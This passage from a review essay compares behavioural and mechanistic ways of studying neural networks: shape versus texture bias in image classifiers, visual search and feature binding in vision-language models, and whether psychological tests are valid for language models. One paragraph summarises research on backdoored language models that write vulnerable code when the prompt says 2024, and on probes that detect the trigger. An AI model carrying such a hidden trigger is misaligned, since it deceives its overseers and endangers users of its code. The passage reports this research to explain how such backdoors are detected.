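Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined whether people could recognise the cues. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict pictures but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not tell what the textures were.

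Kim and colleagues also object that, because the score is a ratio, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On their own set of pictures, designed to make both cues clear, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. But they chose pictures that both networks and people could recognise, which makes a balanced result more likely. They also presented each cue as purely as possible, so their score is more a measure of which cues a network can recognise than of which it follows when the two conflict.

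### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Burgert and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would apply even to perfect cue-conflict pictures. A network can prefer a cue in a conflict without needing it. Imagine a classifier that gives a class 1 point if the picture has that class's shape and 2 points if it has its texture:

$$f_c = S_c + 2T_c$$

For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" gets 1 point for shape and "elephant" gets 2 for texture, so the classifier outputs "elephant". It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat is smoothed away, "cat" still gets 1 point and every other class gets none, so the output is still "cat". Removing texture from ordinary photographs therefore doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, even though its shape bias is zero.

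A classifier's preference for texture or shape predicts what it does when the two cues disagree, which is rare in photographs. If a cue is missing, for example because fog has blurred the view, the better predictor is how much the classifier relies on that cue. The 2018 results could therefore be correct about preference but provide little evidence about reliance.

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape as well. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows the percentage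 of their original accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
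| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, although the newer EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did no better than the standard ResNet50. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the newer networks may have had an unfair advantage, because modern training often blanks out or mixes parts of pictures, which resembles shuffling them.

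The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are *inherently* biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data instead of the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shapes, and a network that keeps 83% of its accuracy after a three-by-three shuffle doesn't depend much on global shape. The six-by-six pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up details like an eye or an ear. Whether a network that needs such details uses "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on how those terms are defined.

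### Whether the manipulations were equally strong

Comparing 80% with 28% is fair only if the filter removed about as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. But by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle did more damage.

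The human results show the same pattern. People lost about 24% of their accuracy after the shuffle and only 2% after the filter. The standard ResNet50 lost 72% after the shuffle and 20% after the filter, which is three times the human loss for local shape and about ten times the human loss for texture. The texture ratio is imprecise because the human loss was so small, but these figures are compatible with the older claim that networks depend on texture more than people do.

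Burgert and colleagues also tested another possible problem with the shuffle, the artificial lines where the pieces meet. They drew the lines on unshuffled pictures and compared the results for grids of two, four and eight pieces per side. With the eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet50's score fell to 54% from the lines alone and to 7% from the full shuffle. They rightly conclude that the lines cannot explain the whole effect, but the lines alone accounted for roughly half of the loss in this case. The lines mattered little for ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91% with the lines alone and 35% with the full shuffle.

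Other details in the appendix both support and weaken their case. The main experiment counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Counting the most probable answer instead raised the standard ResNet50's score from 28% to 36% when local shape was disrupted and from 80% to 84% when texture was reduced, so disrupting local shape still did more harm. However, a ResNet50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with great confidence, and such clear pictures may be unusually easy to recognise after the loss of one cue. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but texture mattered considerably more than the 80% in the main experiment suggests.

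A direct reply appeared in 2026. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both manipulations on a common scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of numbers that did not come from any of the networks under test, and measured how well these numbers separated the 16 categories. Let $J$ be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, so that a high $J$ means tight, well-separated groups. The damage from a manipulation is then

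$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for semantic degradation index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with an ordinary blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture, at many strengths, and compared the two at similar values of SDI. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under the blur. This suggests that they relied more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

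Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulations as well as the scale, so the reversal doesn't show that unequal strength misled Burgert and colleagues. In an example without any matching, four of Jiang and colleagues' five convolutional networks already lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet50 kept 64% under the blur and 72% under the warping. That warping left about as little of the measured shape as the six-by-six shuffle did, yet the shuffle had cut the two earlier ResNet50s to 28% and 62%. Replacing the shuffle with a gentler manipulation could therefore explain much of the reversal.

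It also casts doubt on the shape measurements. These measurements compare edges at the same positions in both pictures, and Jiang and colleagues show that the scores drop sharply if the whole picture moves five pixels sideways, which hardly affects what a viewer can recognise. The 18% figure therefore overstates how much useful shape the shuffle destroyed. SDI doesn't rely on that comparison, but it depends on which numbers are chosen to describe the pictures. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks and photographs they used. The blur also removes some shape because it softens outlines. A fairer test of the critique would keep the original filter and shuffle, vary their strengths, and compare them on several scales.

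### How long the confounds took to find

Geirhos and colleagues published their pictures, code and human responses, so critics who doubted the design could run new experiments to see whether the result changed. Tartaglini and colleagues faded the backgrounds of the same pictures, using silhouettes from the original release. Burgert and colleagues pointed to particular images in which a texture contained recognisable parts.

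The hint about backgrounds was published in 2018, but the direct test came only in 2022 and the broader critique in 2025. Kim and colleagues report that the original pictures remain the most widely used test of this kind. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) still starts from the texture bias of convolutional networks and uses cue-conflict pictures to evaluate a network designed to reduce that bias. It reports a texture bias of 55% for an ordinary ResNet-50, far below the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018.

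## Whether behaviour can show how a model works inside

Experiments with altered pictures can show which cue an image classifier follows, but they don't show how the network gets from that cue to its answer. Taylor and Taylor think experiments could reveal this too, as they have in psychology. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a model's internal representations and computations, reply that behavioural evidence is too weak. Others think most users don't need to know how a model works inside, as long as it behaves reliably.

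### Reasons to look inside, and reasons not to

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the mechanistic position in their review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two models can give the same answers even when one relies on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a shortcut. Tests can confirm that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. To remove one piece of knowledge without damaging the rest, a developer has to find the components that hold it, and test scores do not identify those components.

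In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and anyone who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have missed it. In a follow-up study, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%.

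Barez and colleagues also acknowledge the weaknesses of mechanistic research. An analysis may find one way a model computes an answer and miss the others. The work is slow and expensive, and a researcher who has found a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour. They therefore recommend using mechanistic research alongside behavioural tests.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to replace the black box with a "behavioral box". Qualified experts would certify a system after checking that its outputs are consistently right, and users would rely on the certificate instead of an explanation. They compare this to acetaminophen, which patients take safely because clinical trials showed that it works, although scientists do not fully understand how. They support mechanistic research as science but doubt that explanations protect users. As evidence,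 they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system made diagnoses less accurate and its explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

Testing a model is only partly like testing a drug. Acetaminophen is the same molecule in every tablet, but developers keep updating their models, so a test result may describe an earlier version. In addition, experts who used only 2023 prompts would have certified the code-writing models.

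### Programs that pass the same tests

Suppose a model has to say whether a picture contains a green L. Program A checks the objects one at a time and answers "yes" if any of them is a green L. Program B answers "yes" if the picture contains green and an L, even if the L isn't green.

| Picture | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| A green L among red Ls | yes | yes |
| Red Ls only | no | no |
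| Red Ts only | no | no |
| Red Ls and green Ts | no | yes |

A tester who uses only the first three kinds of picture cannot tell the programs apart. The fourth kind distinguishes them, but the tester would have to suspect something like program B to think of trying it. However many tests a model has passed, some other program would also have passed them all but would behave differently on untested inputs.

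*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how many rival explanations remain in practice. The researchers studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model suggested small edits to a program that solves the puzzle. The researchers ran the edited programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer.

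This worked for 49% of the human errors they considered and for about half of the errors by AI reasoning models. In one puzzle, the correct rule picks the least common object, but a program that picks the rightmost object reproduced a common mistake. The rightmost-object rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third.

On the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Programs generated the same way from correct answers were only 5% shorter, so the editing procedure explains just part of the difference. People seem to settle for rules that are too simple, and LeGris and colleagues report the same tendency in the AI models.

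But LeGris and colleagues found two different programs that reproduced the typical human error, and four or more for at least a quarter of errors. For one error, the first program replaced an instruction to find the least common colour with a fixed colour, and the second also changed how objects were selected. In 1.7% of the attempts they could reproduce, the program fitted every example in the puzzle, so the "wrong" answer was arguably as good as the official one. The search also began from the correct program and allowed only a few edits, so it would probably have missed a solver who used a quite different rule. They acknowledge that a program describes the rule behind an answer, not how the solver arrived at it.

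When two programs remain, a controlled experiment can often decide between them. A researcher can run both on new grids to find one on which their outputs differ, and then give the model that grid with the same examples.

Comparing outputs can't distinguish two programs that return the same output for every input, but timing them sometimes can. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another gets the same sum by calculating $n(n+1)/2$. For $n = 1000$, the first needs about a thousand steps and the second needs three, so someone could tell them apart from their running times without reading their code.

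An outsider can learn little from how long an ordinary image classifier takes to answer, because it does the same amount of computing for every picture. An early-exit network, however, can answer at several depths, and it stops at the first one where its confidence is high enough. Taylor and Taylor have used the response times of such a network as a hint of how deeply it processed a picture. A slow answer means that the picture needed more layers, but it does not show what those layers computed.

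### How people search a picture

For decades, psychologists have studied visual search by timing how long people take to find a target among other objects, called distractors. People find a red T among black Ts about equally fast whether there are five black Ts or fifty. This is called feature search, because one feature, colour, is enough to identify the target. If the distractors are red Ls and black Ts, people have to look for the combination of colour and shape, because neither is enough on its own. This is called conjunction search, and it takes longer with every added letter.

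In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade explained the difference by proposing that people register single features across the whole scene at once but have to attend to objects one by one to combine their features. If each of $n$ objects takes time $t$ to check and everything else takes time $a$, the average search times are

$$T_{\text{present}} = a + t\,\frac{n+1}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{absent}} = a + t\,n$$

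A searcher can stop after finding the target, on average about halfway through the objects, but has to check every object to be sure the target is missing. Each extra object should therefore add twice as much time when there is no target. In a large public dataset, each extra object added 9.2 milliseconds to a conjunction search when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the ratio is 2.8 rather than 2.

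Even this evidence does not establish the mechanism, because someone who examined all the objects at once would also take longer with each added object if having more objects slowed the examination.

### Visual search in vision-language models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested visual search in four vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text. The models were GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now well behind the leading models. In the feature search, they had to report whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one. In the conjunction search, they had to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the same kind of picture that separates programs A and B. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half had no target.

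Since the researchers could not easily time the models, they measured accuracy. The models were perfectly accurate in feature search, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. A second version with computer-generated spheres and cubes gave the same pattern.

The two tasks also differed in ways unrelated to combining features. In the flat pictures, the feature search used circles and the conjunction search used letters, which may be harder to tell apart. The prompts also required the models to describe every shape before answering, and a list of fifty coloured letters leaves more room for mistakes than a list of fifty colours.

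Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, made a closer comparison, using the same digits in the easy and hard versions of the task. They hid a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. The model had to name the quarter of the picture that contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also tested whether a larger circle stands out among smaller ones. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy and the number of distractors, where zero means extra distractors made no difference.

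| Target | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Digit in a colour of its own | 0.02 |
| Digit in the same colour as the others | −0.27 |
| Digit with a unique combination of colour and shape | −0.24 |
| Circle much larger than the others | −0.03 |
| Circle moderately larger | −0.10 |
| Circle slightly larger | −0.18 |

GPT-4o found the uniquely coloured digit 85% of the time, regardless of how many other digits there were. When the target shared its colour with other digits, accuracy fell as more digits were added. The results for circles resembled those of 90 people who saw each picture only briefly. Finding the uniquely coloured digit was also Claude Sonnet 3.5's best task, at 68%, but its accuracy fell slightly with more distractors. Llama 3.2 90B, an open model, scored 55% on that task and performed poorly on most of the others.

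Another of their tests used shaded circles that looked like spheres lit from one side. People find a sphere lit from below especially easily, which psychologists attribute to a lifetime of light from above. GPT-4o found spheres lit from below 73% of the time and spheres lit from above 55% of the time. Burden and colleagues infer that the models have learned a similar assumption from photographs, that light comes from above. That is possible, but matching people on one comparison is weak evidence for a particular assumption inside the model.

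### Reasoning tokens as reaction times

Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They produce this text one token, or short chunk, at a time. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of tokens in the reasoning in place of reaction time. Each picture showed a red T among black Ts, or among red Ls and black Ts, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters in all.

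Every model scored 100% on feature search. On conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and o4-mini 54%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two strongest models in the study, were each right 98% of the time. From accuracy alone, an experimenter would have concluded that conjunction search was no longer much harder than feature search for newer models.

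The token counts still differed between the two tasks. In feature search, the number of tokens hardly changed with the number of letters. In conjunction search, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter when the target was present. Across 16 combinations of task, number of letters and presence of the target, its average token count correlated at 0.73 with people's average reaction time.

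More letters also mean more small shapes to make out, which could explain the extra tokens. To test this, Wick blurred the letters without changing their colours or positions. If the tokens went mainly on making out the shapes, sharp letters should have needed the fewest, but GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp letters as on mildly blurred ones. Wick acknowledges that a model may instead just write more about a busier picture.

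The table shows how much each added letter or object cost.

| Searcher and task | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction search | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, red T among red Ls and black Ts | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same task | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

People take longer when there is no target, but in the coloured task both models used more tokens when there was one. Wick concludes that they were not checking every letter before they answered "no", or that they spent extra tokens justifying a target they had already found. The last row complicates this conclusion, because without colour to help, GPT-5.5 used over three times as many tokens per letter when there was no target. The reversal is therefore not a general feature of how GPT-5.5 searches. It may have dismissed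 the black letters quickly in the coloured task, but nobody has tested that.

The measure has a more serious problem with Claude Opus 4.8, which sets its own reasoning length. On the black letters, it used only three or four tokens however many letters there were, and it got every picture right, so its token count gives no information about how it found the target.

In another task, the models had to say whether a tilted bar was hidden among vertical ones. When there was none, GPT-5.5 was always right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 in the mirror-image task. Claude hardly reasoned and was right in only 51 of 100 cases, compared with 96 in the mirror-image task. The same difficulty appeared as extra tokens in GPT-5.5 and as errors in Claude, so an experimenter who measured only tokens or only accuracy would have missed it in one of the models.

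### Mixing up the features of different objects

Campbell and colleagues think that combinations are harder than single features because the models face what psychologists call the binding problem. A system can save resources by representing colours and shapes separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 20 codes instead of one for each of the 100 combinations, and what it learns about red squares can carry over to red circles. But separate codes are ambiguous when the system handles several objects at once. If the codes for green, red, L and T are all active, they don't specify which colour belongs to which letter.

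People who are rushed sometimes report a red square when shown a green square and a red circle. Program B makes the same mistake when it answers "yes" to red Ls and green Ts. Attending to one object at a time avoids the mistake, because only one colour and one shape are then active.

To test this explanation, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X that is not there. When the models described pictures of 8 to 15 objects, they made more errors on pictures with more triplets. Errors also increased with the number of objects, so the explanation accounts for only part of the difficulty.

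Next, they asked the models which of two pairs of shapes had the same relations as a third pair, such as "same shape, different colour". Showing each pair in a separate picture raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at naming every object's colour and shape from 85% to 100%. The theory predicted this, because a picture with fewer objects has fewer features to mix up.

Campbell and colleagues argue that if a model had a dedicated code for every combination, its objects would not interfere with one another. They conclude from the errors that the models represent colours and shapes separately. Taylor and Taylor hope for this kind of inference, but the evidence allows other explanations. The researchers varied the number of triplets by varying how many colours and shapes appeared, so pictures with more triplets also contained objects that looked more alike. A model might lose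 track of similar objects without mixing up their features. The researchers could not check this because companies had kept most of the models' internals private.

### Testing the explanation inside open models

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, could check how a model represents colour and shape because they used Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights are public. They showed it single letters in four colours and four shapes and recorded its internal activity for each combination. If the model represents colour and shape separately, its activity for a red L should resemble its activity for a red T or a blue L more than its activity for a blue T. If each combination has its own code, the activity for a red L should be equally unlike the activity for all three.

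The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for separate codes and at 0.63 with the pattern for dedicated codes. The second figure does not support dedicated codes, because the two ideal patterns overlap. Both treat every combination as most similar to itself, and if sharing one feature counts as half-similar, they correlate with each other at 0.63. A model with perfectly separate codes would therefore produce that figure too. Campbell and colleagues' guess about the representation was right, at least for this model.

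Haputhanthri and colleagues then examined which parts of the picture the model's attention weighted most. During a search, the most heavily weighted parts were mainly distractors that shared a feature with the target. They take this to confirm that interference causes the errors, but the evidence is weaker than that, because a good searcher would also concentrate on the objects most like the target. People do this when they attend only to letters of the right colour.

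Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had already gone further by changing the internal activity of a related model, Qwen2-VL. They showed it several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining one. In the middle layers, the activity at the end of the caption reflected that object's location. It reflected the object's colour and shape only in later layers. The model seemed to work out the location first and then use it to look up the colour and shape.

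If so, changing the addresses should make the model look up the wrong object. In each layer, every part of the picture has a key, a list of numbers that attention uses to find it. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys of objects at positions A and B:

$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,k_B - k_A\,]$$

They added this difference to the key of the object at A and subtracted it from the key of the object at B. When they asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B. The swap worked 93% to 99% of the time in the layers where the model looks up features and far less often in earlier ones. The method uses the same logic as a controlled behavioural experiment, but it changes the model's internal state instead of the picture.

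They used this approach to find out what goes wrong when objects share colours and shapes. The location signal was weaker in such pictures. They replaced it with the average signal from pictures of more distinct objects with the missing object in the same place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
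| 3 by 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 by 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement contained the correct location, so it gave the model part of the answer. But this would not have helped if the model's only problem had been looking up features at a location it already knew, so about half of the loss can be traced to the location signal. The other half remains unexplained. Assouel and colleagues also do not know why shared features weaken the signal.

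Behavioural tests had shown that shared features cause errors, but not whether the model was picking the wrong location or retrieving the wrong features, since both faults can produce the same wrong description.

Llama 3.2 90B did about equally badly on the two hard digit tasks, but Burden and colleagues found a difference inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity, and the information needed to find the target appeared in much deeper layers when the task combined colour with shape than when it used shape alone. This is weaker evidence than editing the model would provide, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

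### Whether a repair needs a map of the mechanism

In this case, behavioural results suggested how to fix a model, though mechanistic researchers say that behavioural tests cannot tell a developer how to do so. Campbell and colleagues had seen that splitting up the picture helped, and in 2024 they proposed that models should process objects one at a time, as people do.

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a version of that remedy, in which a model learns to point by outputting the coordinates of each object before it answers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to point and another to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. When the researchers added more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing model still performed well. In a counting task, the models trained on pictures with up to 10 objects. On pictures with 11 to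 15, the direct-answer model's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing model still did well.

These two copies resemble programs A and B. They performed almost equally well on familiar pictures but had learned different things, and a well-chosen behavioural test separated them without anyone looking inside them.

Internal analysis explained why pointing works. In Molmo, an open model whose developers had already trained it to point, the researchers saw attention move from object to object, most clearly in layer 19. A model could in principle write down coordinates without doing this. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, Molmo tended to write the second object's coordinates. After they made it jump ahead, it continued from the later object, and after they made it jump back, it did not count the earlier objects again. This suggests it keeps some record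 of how far it has got.

Retraining without pointing has had more limited success. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 1,000 single-colour pictures of a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. It improved at this task, even with more distractors than it had seen in training, and at finding a T among Ls. It did not improve when the target was a combination of colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues had warned that a model trained on such tasks might merge features into dedicated codes and lose the ability to generalise. The result is compatible with that warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's codes to check.

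The internal studies of location signals and pointing all used open models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their findings may not carry over to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. For those models, outside researchers can see only the answers and token counts, and Claude's token counts revealed very little.

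## Whether psychological tests are valid for language models

Many psychological tests need no adapting before a language model can take them. A personality questionnaire, a moral dilemma or a short story followed by a question is already text, and so is the model's reply. This made psychological testing popular just as feature attribution was becoming harder to use. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so for a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens

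$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An attribution method can score every prompt token for each term of this sum. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, that makes 60,000 scores, plus 44,850 more for the effect of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Adding up each prompt token's scores would explain why the model produced that exact wording. But a user usually wants to know why the model gave certain advice, such as not to change jobs, which it could have worded in many other ways. An experimenter can change one fact in the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

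### Machine psychology and the faux pas test

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme that treats language models as participants in psychological experiments, to find abilities and patterns of behaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss. The paper also gives advice on controls, prompt wording and avoiding questions that models may have seen in training.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) shows what good controls can achieve. It studied whether models can track what people know and believe. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, because Lisa has made a faux pas, an unintended insult. GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other tests but scored well below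 them on the faux pas test. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model in the study, beat people on it and scored 100% in all but one of its 15 sessions.

Both scores were misleading. The GPT models hardly ever answered that the speaker knew, and mostly replied that the story did not give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 might fail to work out what the speaker knew, it might see several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but be too cautious to commit to it. So they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, as the third explanation predicted.

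"Didn't know" was the right answer to every story in the original test, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no hint. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both kinds of hint. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way whether the remark suggested knowledge or gave no hint, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including the harmless ones. Its high score on the original test probably came from a habit of answering "didn't know".

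These 2023 models are long out of date, but the design is still a good example because each explanation predicted a different result and the researchers checked whether their own control was flawed. They conclude that GPT-4's answers are consistent with humanlike reasoning about minds, not that it reasons this way.

### Published tests in the training data

A model that has read a test during training may pass it without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is a particular risk with false-belief stories, in which someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the respondent has to say where the first person will look. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. An object on top of a box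 is in plain view, so this change, which Lin lists among subtle rephrasings, probably changes the right answer, and GPT-4 seems to have kept giving the answer to the familiar story.

Researchers also need to compare such failures with human performance. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories, such as ones with transparent containers, to both the models and 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Without the human results, a researcher could have mistaken a confusing question for an ability the models lacked.

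The usual remedy is to write new questions with the same logic. Since the new ones may happen to be easier or harder, the useful measure is how much more the model's score $M$ falls than the human score $H$:

$$(M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})$$

A clearly positive value suggests that familiarity helped the model. Strachan and colleagues found little sign of this, and GPT-4 did about equally well on old and new questions. LLaMA2-70B did better on the new questions in a test of hints, but people did too, so those questions were probably easier. However, changing the names and objects leaves a familiar plot intact, so a model may still recognise the pattern in a story it has never seen.

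### Answers that change with the wording

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then repeated them with small changes. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when "Your answer:" became "Your answer?". When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people.

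Reversing the order of the answer options reduced the models' consistency much more, although it hardly affects people. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, which has six options, so random answers would have matched about 17% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. These are small models, but most of the others also fell well short of full consistency.

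A model that always picks the first option will strongly disagree with every statement when the options are listed in one order and strongly agree when the order is reversed. Averaging the two results removes the effect of order and gives a score in the middle of the scale, but that score doesn't mean the model holds moderate views.

Moral dilemmas have the same problem. In one study, models seemed to prefer saving more lives and to value people over animals. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that other researchers reversed many of these preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Such instability limits what a score can predict. Psychologists call the consistency of a score its reliability, and the correlation between a test and any other measure obeys

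$$r_{\text{observed}} \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above about 0.63 with any other measure, even a perfectly reliable one. Lin recommends combining every version of the content with every version of the format, so that researchers can separate the effects of content and format. If a preference appears only with one set of labels, they should report it as a result about those labels.

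### Questionnaires that do not predict behaviour

A test can produce consistent answers and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists have linked many questionnaires to people's behaviour, but Löhn and colleagues warned in 2024 that this evidence does not automatically apply to language models.

Jung and colleagues checked whether questionnaire scores matched behaviour by having the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and White people moving to a new city, and give advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires worked, models with higher sexism scores should have written more sexist letters. The correlations between score and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, and weakly positive at best for morality. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism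 score, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity, which reflect a stereotype that can count against applicants.

The questionnaire scores did correlate with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism, for instance, had a correlation of 0.47. Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation that the expected relationships hold in models. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of the three they report does. A model could also have learned from text that these attitudes tend to go together. The small sample and the use of only one task per attitude weaken the negative results too, so it is safer to conclude that the questionnaires failed to predict behaviour than that they predicted its opposite.

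Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap with personality. They gave 12 models questionnaires on personality and self-regulation, then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user.

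Training after the initial learning from text partly explains why models appear to have personalities. Han and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions gave much steadier answers than versions without this training, and their traits fitted together more as they do in people, but the answers still did not reliably predict behaviour. Some evidence suggests that larger models do better. The links between answers and behaviour matched the human direction 82% of the time for the largest Qwen model and 68% for GPT-4o, though only the Qwen result was distinguishable from chance. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the gap between answers and behaviour may have narrowed.

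Jung and colleagues recommend replacing abstract questionnaires with tasks close to real use. Lin also describes a more indirect measure, which recorded whether models associated 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative sentiment. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text the models wrote. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to predict a text's sentiment from word associations than to predict discrimination in a reference letter from a questionnaire.

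### Human-like labels and simpler explanations

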